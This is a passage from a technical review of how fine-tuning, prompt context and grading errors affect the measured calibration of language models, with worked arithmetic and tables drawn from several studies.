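| DPO | 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.120 |

ECE fell under all three methods. As a share of the ceiling, however, it rose from 91% to about 95% after GRPO and DPO, so these models were close to certain of nearly every answer. Their ECE fell because they made fewer mistakes, as Xie and colleagues also conclude. Only supervised tuning brought confidence down towards accuracy.

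The experiment shows that supervised tuning on labelled examples of the same tasks can undo the sharpness, and that the other two methods leave it in place. It doesn't show that preference training damages a calibrated model, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning.

Further reinforcement learning may change calibration little once a model has been tuned. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured confidence from 16 samples per question, scoring it 1 when all samples agreed and 0.5 when they divided evenly between two meanings. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, ECE went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral.

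Those small changes can hide a rise in confidence. On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, Llama's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 30.8%. Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, ECE would have fallen by 0.12 if mean confidence had stayed the same. It fell by only 0.04, so mean confidence must have risen by about eight points. Yu and colleagues explain that every wrong answer scores zero, whether or not it agrees with the others. A model can therefore learn to repeat one mistake.

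Sharpening is not limited to preference training, though. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random according to stated odds, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They repeated each request 200 times and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated odds. For OLMo 2, a family whose developers released a version after each training stage, the average over five tasks was:

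| Training stage | Share of answers out of place |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.442 |

Supervised tuning accounts for about 40% of the total rise, and DPO for slightly more. Agreement also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised with no RLHF. Additional training alone doesn't explain the rise, because a version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly for coding, had about the same agreement as the original base model (0.168 against 0.203).

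These results show that tuned models repeat themselves even when the prompt asks for variety. Such prompts have no right answer, so the results can't show a change in calibration, but the same cause may explain some of the models' high agreement on factual questions.

### Small samples and weak majorities

The same samples determine which answer is most common and how common it is, so chance pushes the measured agreement up. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and we sample it five times. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, the more common answer appears three times in 20 of them, four times in 10 and five times in 2, so the measured agreement averages 69% rather than 50%.

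| True split | 5 samples | 10 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 69% | 62% | 56% |
| 70:30 | 75% | 71% | 70% |
| 90:10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The bias is worse when the model spreads its probability over many answers. With ten equally likely answers, each has a true share of 10%, but five samples give an average agreement of 36%.

The bias affects comparisons before and after tuning because it is large for spread-out distributions and almost absent for sharp ones. Suppose a calibrated base model is split 50:50, and tuning sharpens the split to 92:8 while accuracy stays at 50%. The true gap between agreement and accuracy grows from zero to 0.42. With five samples, the measured gap grows from 0.19 to 0.42, which understates the increase by nearly half. With 50 samples, as Nakkiran and colleagues used, the bias in this example is about six points. A researcher could remove the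 bias by choosing the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half.

Scoring only the most common answer causes a different problem for models that reason. Nakkiran and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a base model's most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but often didn't make up a large share of the samples. If the right answer appears in 55% of samples for each question and the rest contain various wrong answers, the most common answer is right nearly every time. Confidence is then 55% and accuracy is close to 100%, so the model looks underconfident by about 45 percentage points.

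Underconfident is a fair description of the consensus answer, but most users see a single answer. A randomly chosen sample is right 55% of the time, which matches the 55% agreement. Yu and colleagues average accuracy over all the samples when they compute ECE. Doing the same here, with agreement still used as the confidence, would make the apparent underconfidence disappear.

The choice of questions can also determine whether tuning seems to help. If tuning raises the right answer's share of the samples from 55% to 90%, the calibration error of the consensus answer falls from about 0.45 to 0.10. The same increase in agreement would raise the error on questions where the most common answer is usually wrong. Greater agreement can therefore cause both an improvement on easy mathematics problems and a decline on obscure facts.

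### The 2023 study that blamed instruction tuning

Two years before the Mistral comparison, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the training stages in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They ran supervised fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B for three passes over either Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model generated from a small set of human-written tasks, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They then applied RLHF to a model tuned on Alpaca, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses.

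One study used token probabilities to measure expected calibration error (ECE), with ten bins, on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing the answer letter on MMLU. Supervised tuning generally made calibration worse, and in almost every setup calibration worsened further with more training. Tuning on Alpaca did more harm than tuning on OpenAssistant. RLHF caused no significant further harm, even after three passes. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so changes in accuracy are unlikely to explain the pattern.

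| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B |
| Preference training | PPO with LoRA | DPO |
| Confidence | Probability of one token | Agreement among 50 samples, grouped by meaning |
| Questions | Text continuation, names, MMLU | Open-ended mathematics and factual questions |
| Accuracy between stages | Roughly stable | Not held equal |
| Main damage | Supervised tuning | Preference training |

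The two results don't contradict each other, because too many things differ between them. The most important difference may be the training method. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for RLHF, and in their own supervised experiments LoRA harmed calibration much less than updating all the weights did. Extra passes over the instruction data with LoRA often raised ECE by only about 0.001, while the most damaging supervised tuning updated every weight. The small effect they found for RLHF may therefore be due to LoRA.

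The damage from supervised tuning is also compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. Cross-entropy favours calibration on text like the training data, and only while the loss on new text is low. Three passes over a small, repetitive dataset could lower the training loss while making predictions on other text worse. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration then deteriorated quickly, as we would expect from overfitting.

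The readings differ most on the two text-prediction tasks. A tuned model may continue a Wikipedia passage in different words without changing the claim, which affects next-token probabilities but would not affect agreement after grouping by meaning. MMLU allows a closer comparison because each answer is one letter, so the two readings should nearly coincide. But recognising the right option among four is a different task from producing an answer, so even a matching MMLU result for Mistral would not show which training stage harms calibration on open-ended questions.

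## The same answer scored in different contexts

The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. "Paris" is a likely next word when the prompt asks for a short guess, but it is less likely after a plain question, because a chat model might well begin with "The capital of France is". Kim and Kang measured this effect by scoring the same answers after different prompts.

They gave five instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for a short guess and the probability that it is correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU, all without answer options. That makes 20 combinations of model and dataset. From then on, each guess, its stated probability and its grade stayed fixed. Only the token confidence could change, and Kim and Kang read it, as the geometric mean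 of the guess's token probabilities, in three contexts:

- The user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the guess. This is the bare question.
- The user's message is the question alone, and the reply begins with "Answer:" and then the guess.
- The user's message is the full confidence prompt, and the reply begins with "Guess:" and then the guess. The model originally produced its guess here.

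| Token confidence read after | Mean | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Confidence prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Average ECE is almost the same after the bare question and after the confidence prompt, but the errors are in opposite directions. Mean token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the confidence prompt.

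The comparison with stated confidence changed just as much. The gap between the two, measured as the ECE of stated confidence minus the ECE of token confidence, had an average absolute value of 0.304 after the bare question. Switching to the confidence prompt changed the gap by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch changed which measure had the lower ECE, and in all eight the 95% intervals for the gap excluded zero in both contexts. These changes don't show up in the signed average over all the models and datasets, which only went from 0.124 to 0.126.

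### Why accuracy decides which context looks better

Token confidence averages about 15% after the bare question and 73% after the confidence prompt. The context whose average confidence is closer to accuracy usually has the lower ECE, as with Llama's stated confidence before and after tuning. Token confidence should therefore look better calibrated after the bare question when accuracy is below about 44%, the midpoint of the two averages, and after the confidence prompt when accuracy is higher.

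The results follow this arithmetic closely. Token confidence had the lower ECE after the confidence prompt in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

AUROC does not depend on accuracy in this way, and its rise shows that the shift can't be only a change of scale. Suppose a right answer has a token confidence of 0.10 after the bare question and a wrong one has 0.15, but after the confidence prompt they have 0.90 and 0.70. The right answer now ranks above the wrong one, and no strictly increasing function of the original confidences could reverse their order.

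The AUROC of token confidence, which is the share of right–wrong pairs it puts in the correct order, rose in all 20 combinations, on average from about 57% to 76%. The AUROC of stated confidence was 70.2%, so token confidence ranked the answers worse than stated confidence in one context and better in the other.

Kim and Kang also corrected the scale directly by fitting the best non-decreasing curve from token confidence to accuracy, separately in each context. The Brier scores still differed, at 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the confidence prompt. Applying the curve from one context to token confidences from the other worsened the Brier score by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction. A confidence threshold chosen under one prompt may therefore be useless under another.

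### Which part of the prompt matters

The confidence prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang built it up in stages and scored the same guesses at each stage. The table gives the average AUROC of token confidence for four versions of the user's message, with either label at the start of the reply.

| User's message | Reply begins "Answer:" | Reply begins "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
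| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Request for a short guess only | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the probability request | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The biggest improvement comes from telling the model to give only a short guess. With the "Answer:" label, this instruction also raised mean token confidence from 0.185 to 0.562. Asking for a probability leaves the ranking about the same or slightly worse. The two columns show that the size of each step depends on the order of the edits, so no single phrase accounts for a fixed share of the shift.

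A likely explanation is that, after a plain question, the score for "Paris" depends both on how much probability the model gives Paris as the answer and on how likely it is to open a reply with a single word. The second factor has little to do with whether the answer is right, and an instruction to answer briefly removes much of the noise it adds.

Switching from the short-guess instruction to the full confidence prompt changes the ECE gap by only 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050, and no clear flips remain. Much of the headline shift of 0.287 therefore comes from using the bare question as the baseline, which is a poor context for measuring the probability a chat model assigns to a short answer.

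Scores after the confidence prompt were also high because the models chose their guesses there by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. To see how much this matters, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction. The two answers to a question differed about 60% of the time. In those cases, the answer from the confidence prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other one when both followed the confidence prompt, and 0.016 lower when both followed the bare question.

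This advantage can't explain the whole improvement in ranking, though. For the second set of answers, token AUROC rose from 0.573 after the bare question to 0.730 after the confidence prompt, even though that prompt had not produced them. It was 0.775 after the prompt that produced them.

Larger models are no more stable. In three Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and a Ministral model with 14 billion, the average shift in the ECE gap was between 0.306 and 0.359. When the models saw multiple-choice options and replied with a letter, the average shift fell to 0.071, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B. One prompt asked for only a letter and the other for a letter and a probability, so the model had little freedom in how to begin its reply to either. The smaller shift is somewhat reassuring about the multiple-choice comparisons of Proskurina and colleagues, although Qwen3.5-9B still shifted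 by 0.343 on SciQ.

### What weaker shifts in base models mean for a before-and-after test

Kim and Kang repeated the test on the base versions of the five models. The ECE gap shifted by 0.140 on average, and the interval for the shift excluded zero in 11 of the 20 combinations. The AUROC gap shifted by 0.137 on average, and the interval excluded zero in 12. Token AUROC rose in only nine of the 20 combinations, so moving to the confidence prompt no longer had a consistent effect on ranking.

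These figures are rough because base models often didn't answer in the requested format. The share of usable questions was 97% for Qwen3.5-9B but only 16% for Llama-3-8B and 12% for Ministral-3-8B (about 470 questions across four datasets). Small samples widen the intervals. They also inflate an average of absolute shifts, because noise in either direction counts as a shift, so the true effect in base models may be smaller than 0.140. The usable questions may also be unrepresentative, since they are only the ones on which the model followed the format.

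Even so, a difference this large complicates studies of fine-tuning. Giving both models the same prompt removes the prompt's effect from the comparison only if the prompt affects both models equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a mean token confidence of 0.40 after a bare question and 0.50 after a request for a short guess, while its tuned version has 0.15 and 0.70. Tuning then appears to lower confidence by 25 points under the first prompt and to raise it by 20 under the second. Both measurements are correct, but each shows the effect of tuning only under the prompt used.

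A real example involves a single space. Many researchers end a multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and read the probability of each letter. Models usually have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front, so the researcher has to decide whether the space belongs to the prompt or to the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried both on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test set. Four of their models came in base and tuned versions:

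| Base → tuned | ECE, space in the prompt | ECE, space in the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.074 → 0.203 | 0.017 → 0.204 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.014 → 0.128 | 0.005 → 0.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 → 0.042 | 0.005 → 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 → 0.039 | 0.012 → 0.049 |

Moving the space cut the base Gemma model's ECE by three quarters but did not change the tuned model's. Depending on where the space is, the measured rise in ECE from tuning is 0.13 or 0.19 for Gemma and 0.016 or 0.033 for the smaller Llama model. The position hardly matters for Mistral. ECE rose in all eight comparisons, so moving the space changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The tuned models also received a chat template and different instructions, so the rises are not due to tuning alone.

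### Tuning with and without the chat template

Most studies give the base model plain text and the tuned model its chat template, so they change the model and the context together. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two changes by testing the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The table gives their token-probability results on MMLU in that order.

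| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.118 → 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.080 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.240 → 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.113 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.384 → 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.223 → 0.245 |
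| Average | 68.1% → 71.8% → 72.9% | 0.062 → 0.193 → 0.220 |

ECE rose by 13.1 percentage points on average with tuning and by another 2.7 with the template. Both ECE and accuracy rose in every model at each step.

The rise in accuracy makes the result more convincing, because a fall in accuracy could have raised ECE by itself. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points at the first step, which alone should have lowered the ECE of an overconfident model by about 0.037. Even if the base models were underconfident, a uniform improvement of 3.7 points could have added only about 0.037, well short of 0.131, so the confidence values must have changed. The Brier score, which normally improves with accuracy, also worsened from 0.153 to 0.217 and then to 0.232.

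The template's contribution is less certain because the prompt's wording also changed. The plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the templated one includes an instruction to answer the question. Kim and Kang found that instructions can matter more than where the answer begins, so some of the 2.7 points may come from the new wording. There is also no test of a base model with the template, which might have raised that model's ECE too.

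Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report how many questions they used, but the sample was probably small. Of their 18 accuracy figures, 15 match a whole number of right answers out of 285, or five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With 285 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.07, and the base models' average was no higher, at 0.062. Chance inflates low ECEs more than high ones, so a small sample would tend to make the damage from tuning look smaller.

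### Whether the scores cover one option or four

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they computed calibration from the probabilities of all four options, but one of their results is inconsistent with this. With its template, Gemma 3 4B has an accuracy of 58.1% and a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options cannot be that high.

The four probabilities can't add up to more than 1. On a question the model gets wrong, the worst case is a probability of 1 on a wrong option and 0 on the right one. The squared errors are then 1 and 1, with zeros for the other two options, so the average is 0.5. On a question the model gets right, the right option has the highest probability of the four, and the average squared error can't exceed 0.25. The upper limit for this model is therefore:

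0.419 × 0.5 + 0.581 × 0.25 = 0.355

Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the limit to 0.318. Without the template, the same model also exceeds the limit, with a Brier score of 0.381 at 57.0% accuracy.

The reported ECE of 0.421 and Brier score of 0.416 closely match what a model would get if it were certain of every answer it chose and only the chosen option were scored. Both scores would then equal its error rate, which is 0.419 here. If the scores were averaged over all four options, the same model would get about 0.21 on both.

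The appendices do not explain the discrepancy, and the paper links no code that could. Most likely, the token-probability scores in the table cover only the chosen answers, despite the description. If so, the argument from accuracy applies in full, because the rated answers are the model's own choices, but these ECEs aren't comparable with scores over all four options. *Mind the Gap* may have the reverse problem. Its formula covers only the predicted answer, but its ECE of 0.204 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B is about what a nearly certain model would get over all four options.

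This doubt does not apply to the experiments in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models for their confidence. They asked about each option in turn, and Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.713 when it stated its confidence as a percentage. A model that was certain of every answer it chose would have an ECE of only 0.419 if only those answers were scored, so the 0.713 must include confidence in options the model would have rejected.

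### Attributing an answer to the model or to the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used the chat template to test whether tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In one condition, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains the answer, and the user then asks how confident the model is. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer. They tested every option of each MMLU question in both conditions and measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

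Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, by an average of 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. The difference varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. In GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, it was 8 to 22 points, depending on how confidence was measured. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options, although it was not clear in every model on every task.

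The paper calls this an ownership bias and notes that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. Its explanation is that a model trusts its own answer because it assumes it would not have given one it doubted.

The experiment can't quite establish this. Because the researchers inserted every option in turn, at least three of every four answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen. The wording also changed, at least in the prompts for percentages and phrases, which refer to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The experiment does establish that several cues together, all presenting the answer as the model's own, raise the model's confidence.

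Kim and Kang instead put different answers in the same place, after "Guess:" in the model's reply, and let the model complete only the probability. On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. Agreeing with the answer therefore made little difference when the position and wording were held fixed. The models and prompts differ from those in the attribution experiment, but the small effect suggests that much of the ownership bias comes from how the answer is presented.

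Correctness didn't make much difference either, with the reference answer getting only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer. Spelling mattered more. On TriviaQA, replacing the first accepted alias with the standard form of the same answer raised stated confidence by 0.114. When the reference answer was written as that alias, it got slightly less confidence than the wrong answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. The choice has a large effect on how harmful tuning appears. These are average ECEs over the six models, with all four options rated:

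| Confidence reading | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

For percentages, tuning seems to raise ECE by 0.215 when the answer is in the assistant's turn but by only 0.036 when it is in the user's. For phrases, putting the answer in the user's turn makes the tuned models look better calibrated than the base models. A base model has no assistant's turn, so neither placement has an exact equivalent before tuning. The plain-prompt columns avoid this problem, and they show that ECE rose by between 0.113 and 0.176 with tuning.

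Lower ECE in the user's turn doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. The confidence values for a question's four options should add up to 100%, but their average total was between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's. When confidence is this inflated, almost anything that lowers it will reduce ECE. A model that gave every option 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's turn, the six models averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only phrases scored better than that, and only slightly. The two Qwen models were exceptions, with Brier scores of about 0.06 for phrases, so they must have distinguished right options from wrong ones well.

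### What each experiment holds fixed

| | Changed on purpose | Held fixed | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer after several prompts | Text before the answer | Model, answer, stated confidence, grade | Whether the model would give that answer after that text |
| Tuning, plain prompt | Model weights | Questions and prompt | Chosen answers and accuracy |
| Adding the template | Chat template | Questions and model weights | Instruction wording, chosen answers and accuracy |
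| Attribution to model or user | Who appears to have given the answer | Model, question, rated answer, grade | Wording of the prompt, and whether the model would choose that answer |

Kim and Kang score the same answer in every context, so its accuracy can't vary, and they can be sure that the text before the answer caused the shifts. But most of their token scores describe an answer the model might never have given in that context. Their design can't rank whole prompting methods, because in practice each prompt would produce its own answers with its own accuracy.

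The three-way comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues uses the answers each model naturally gives, so its scores are closer to what a user would see. But the base and tuned models may be right on different questions. Neither group had a base model and its tuned version score the same set of answers under several prompts, which would show how much of the change in confidence remains when both the answers and the context are the same.

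## When the grader misses correct answers

Calibration scores compare confidence with grades, so any grading mistake carries over into the score. On a multiple-choice test, the grader only has to find a letter, but on open questions a program usually has to decide whether an answer such as "The capital of France is Paris" matches the reference answer "Paris".

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives every answer 60% confidence. It answers in long sentences, and a string-matching grader misses 25% of its correct answers. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer briefly, and the grader misses only 5% of its correct answers.

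| | True accuracy | Confidence | Correct answers missed | Measured accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 60% | 25% | 45% | 15 points |
| After tuning | 60% | 60% | 5% | 57% | 3 points |

Tuning didn't change the model's knowledge or its confidence, and the model was perfectly calibrated both before and after. But a team that trusted this grader would report that tuning raised accuracy by 12 points and cut ECE from 0.15 to 0.03.

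If the true accuracy is a, and the grader misses a share m of the right answers and accepts a share f of the wrong ones, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Marking correct answers wrong pushes the measurement towards overconfidence, and marking wrong answers correct pushes it towards underconfidence. Either mistake can also hide real miscalibration. If the model in the example had a confidence of 45%, it would be underconfident by 15 points, but its ECE would be zero under the first grader.

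When confidence varies, missed answers distort the whole calibration curve. Suppose the grader misses 25% of correct answers at every confidence level. A perfectly calibrated model's answers at 40% confidence then appear to be right 30% of the time, and those at 90% appear to be right 67.5% of the time. The model looks overconfident by 10 percentage points at 40% confidence and by 22.5 points at 90%. A larger test makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct the error.

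If people regrade a sample of the answers, the researcher can estimate m and f and solve the formula for the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − m − f)

Fine-tuning can change both of the grader's error rates, so each version of the model needs its own sample. With 200 correct answers in the sample, a miss rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 points, which adds about 2.5 points of uncertainty to the corrected accuracy. Correcting ECE is harder because it requires the error rates at each confidence level.

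### Why graders reject long answers

Python's standard string comparison doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total length of both strings. "Paris" has 5 characters and "The capital of France is Paris" has 30, so their similarity is 10/35, or 0.29. Graders that use this method often require a similarity of about 0.85, so they would reject this correct answer. Researchers who test people have the same problem. In *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) found that their string matcher had rejected 54 correct two-word answers, such as "Julia Child" where the reference was "Child", and they corrected the grades by hand.

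Multiple-choice grading can also penalise long answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a grader that searched the whole response and counted the last option mentioned as the answer. A model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong could lose the point. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. If confidence stayed the same, a false gain of that size could lower an overconfident model's ECE by almost 0.30. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that length doesn't affect exact matching of letters or numbers, unless longer responses are harder for the grader to parse and it marks unparseable responses as wrong.

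Grading mistakes affect AUROC differently. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that mistakes unrelated to confidence add noise and at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5. Mistakes related to confidence bias it, and can make useless confidence values look informative.

For example, suppose half of a model's 100 answers are short and half are long, and 60% of each group are right. The model has 90% confidence in the short answers and 70% in the long ones. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence depends only on length and both groups are equally accurate. If the grader misses half of the long correct answers, it marks 30 short and 15 long answers right, and 20 short and 35 long answers wrong, which raises the measured AUROC to 0.65.

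Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders on four models' answers to four sets of questions. Answer length, used as a measure of uncertainty, did about as well as real uncertainty methods when graders relied on word overlap or numerical representations of meaning, but it came last when a language model did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with people on 450 answers that four annotators had each judged. Santilli and colleagues recommend these graders, but only after they have been checked against human grades. They also warn against using the same model as the grader and as part of the confidence measure, because its mistakes could then affect both.

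### A corrected grader and a withdrawn finding

In July 2026, Jon-Paul Cacioli posted a third version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, withdrawing one of its main findings because of grading errors. In the study, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another factual dataset, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. The study measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The original grader accepted an answer if it matched a listed alias exactly or had a string similarity of at least 0.85 to one.

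A comparison with 1,200 human grades showed that this grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. At those miss rates, two models that are both right 60% of the time would appear to differ in accuracy by 16 points. The corrected grader also accepts any answer that contains an alias as an unbroken sequence of words, including the sentence about Paris. Agreement with human grades rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and a blind check of 630 more answers found a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

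The table shows the scores at temperature 1 before and after the correction. Normalized information is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Normalized information, TriviaQA | Normalized information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.839 → 0.847 | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.140 → 0.145 |
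| Mistral-7B, tuned | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.855 → 0.792 | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.243 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.192 → 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.747 → 0.760 | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.108 → 0.108 |

With the corrected grades, Mistral's confidence dropped from the most informative of the four models to third on TriviaQA, and from first to last on Natural Questions. The second version had reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with a perfect inverse ranking on TriviaQA. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with only four models, since 4 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation at least that negative.

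The correct answers that the grader missed were not a random selection. Random misses would have pulled Mistral's AUROC towards 0.5, but it was higher with the faulty grades than with the corrected ones. The correction moved 13.3% of Mistral's answers from wrong to right. If those answers had ranked exactly like the ones that stayed wrong, AUROC would have fallen to about 0.77. It fell to 0.79, so the model's confidence in the missed answers was only slightly higher than in its wrong ones. This is probably because many of the missed answers were full sentences, and token confidence also reflects uncertainty about wording.

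Several other findings held after the correction. Confidence is least informative on science and technology questions for all four models, although Gemma's geography score is almost as low. The models still differ in how widely confidence varies among wrong answers relative to right ones, and their order is the same on both datasets. Models with more informative confidence also gain more accuracy when they answer only the half of the questions on which they are most confident. The base Llama model gains 26.3 points this way and Gemma 17.4. The rankings by informativeness and by accuracy gain match exactly, which is unsurprising because both come from the same confidence values and grades. The paper describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both datasets, but its corrected table has Mistral lower on Natural Questions.

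The two Llama models are a base model and its instruction-tuned version. After tuning, normalized information is lower on TriviaQA (0.263 against 0.300, with confidence intervals that barely overlap) and slightly higher on Natural Questions. The correction raised the two models' TriviaQA accuracies by similar amounts, 5.0 and 4.1 points, so grading errors probably distort this comparison less than the ones with Mistral. The comparison doesn't clearly show that tuning made token confidence less informative.

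The corrected grades still contain many errors. In the blind check of seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new grader rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. If the average rate applied to Mistral on TriviaQA, its true accuracy would be about 64% instead of 56%.

### Separating knowledge from self-monitoring

Psychologists call judgments about one's own thinking metacognition, and they have long tried to measure it separately from knowledge. Simple agreement between confidence and correctness doesn't separate the two because, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out, a model that always claims to know the answer would get a score equal to its accuracy.

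AUROC over a model's own right and wrong answers avoids this problem, but it still depends on how hard the task is. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) found that people's AUROC was much higher on easier versions of two-choice tasks than on harder ones. The average effect size was 2.29, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

The usual remedy comes from signal detection theory. When someone has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative, the theory assumes that each sentence produces some internal evidence. The evidence from positive sentences follows one bell curve, and the evidence from negative sentences follows another. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′. For an unbiased decision-maker, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution:

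accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

A d′ of 1 means 69% accuracy, and a d′ of 2 means 84%. An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answers, and be most confident when that evidence lies far from the point where the curves cross. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the researcher recorded. If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, so its confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers. A ratio above 1 means the confidence uses extra information.

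*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-choice tasks. One task was to detect whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5 was much better at this task, with a d′ more than twice as large as either of the others', but its advantage in the ratio was too small to show conclusively that it was better at judging its own answers.

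The ratio depends on difficulty much less than AUROC does, with an average effect size of −0.18 in Rahnev's data. It is not fully independent, though. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 participants and concluded that no current measure was independent of task performance.

### Why the ratio fails on open questions

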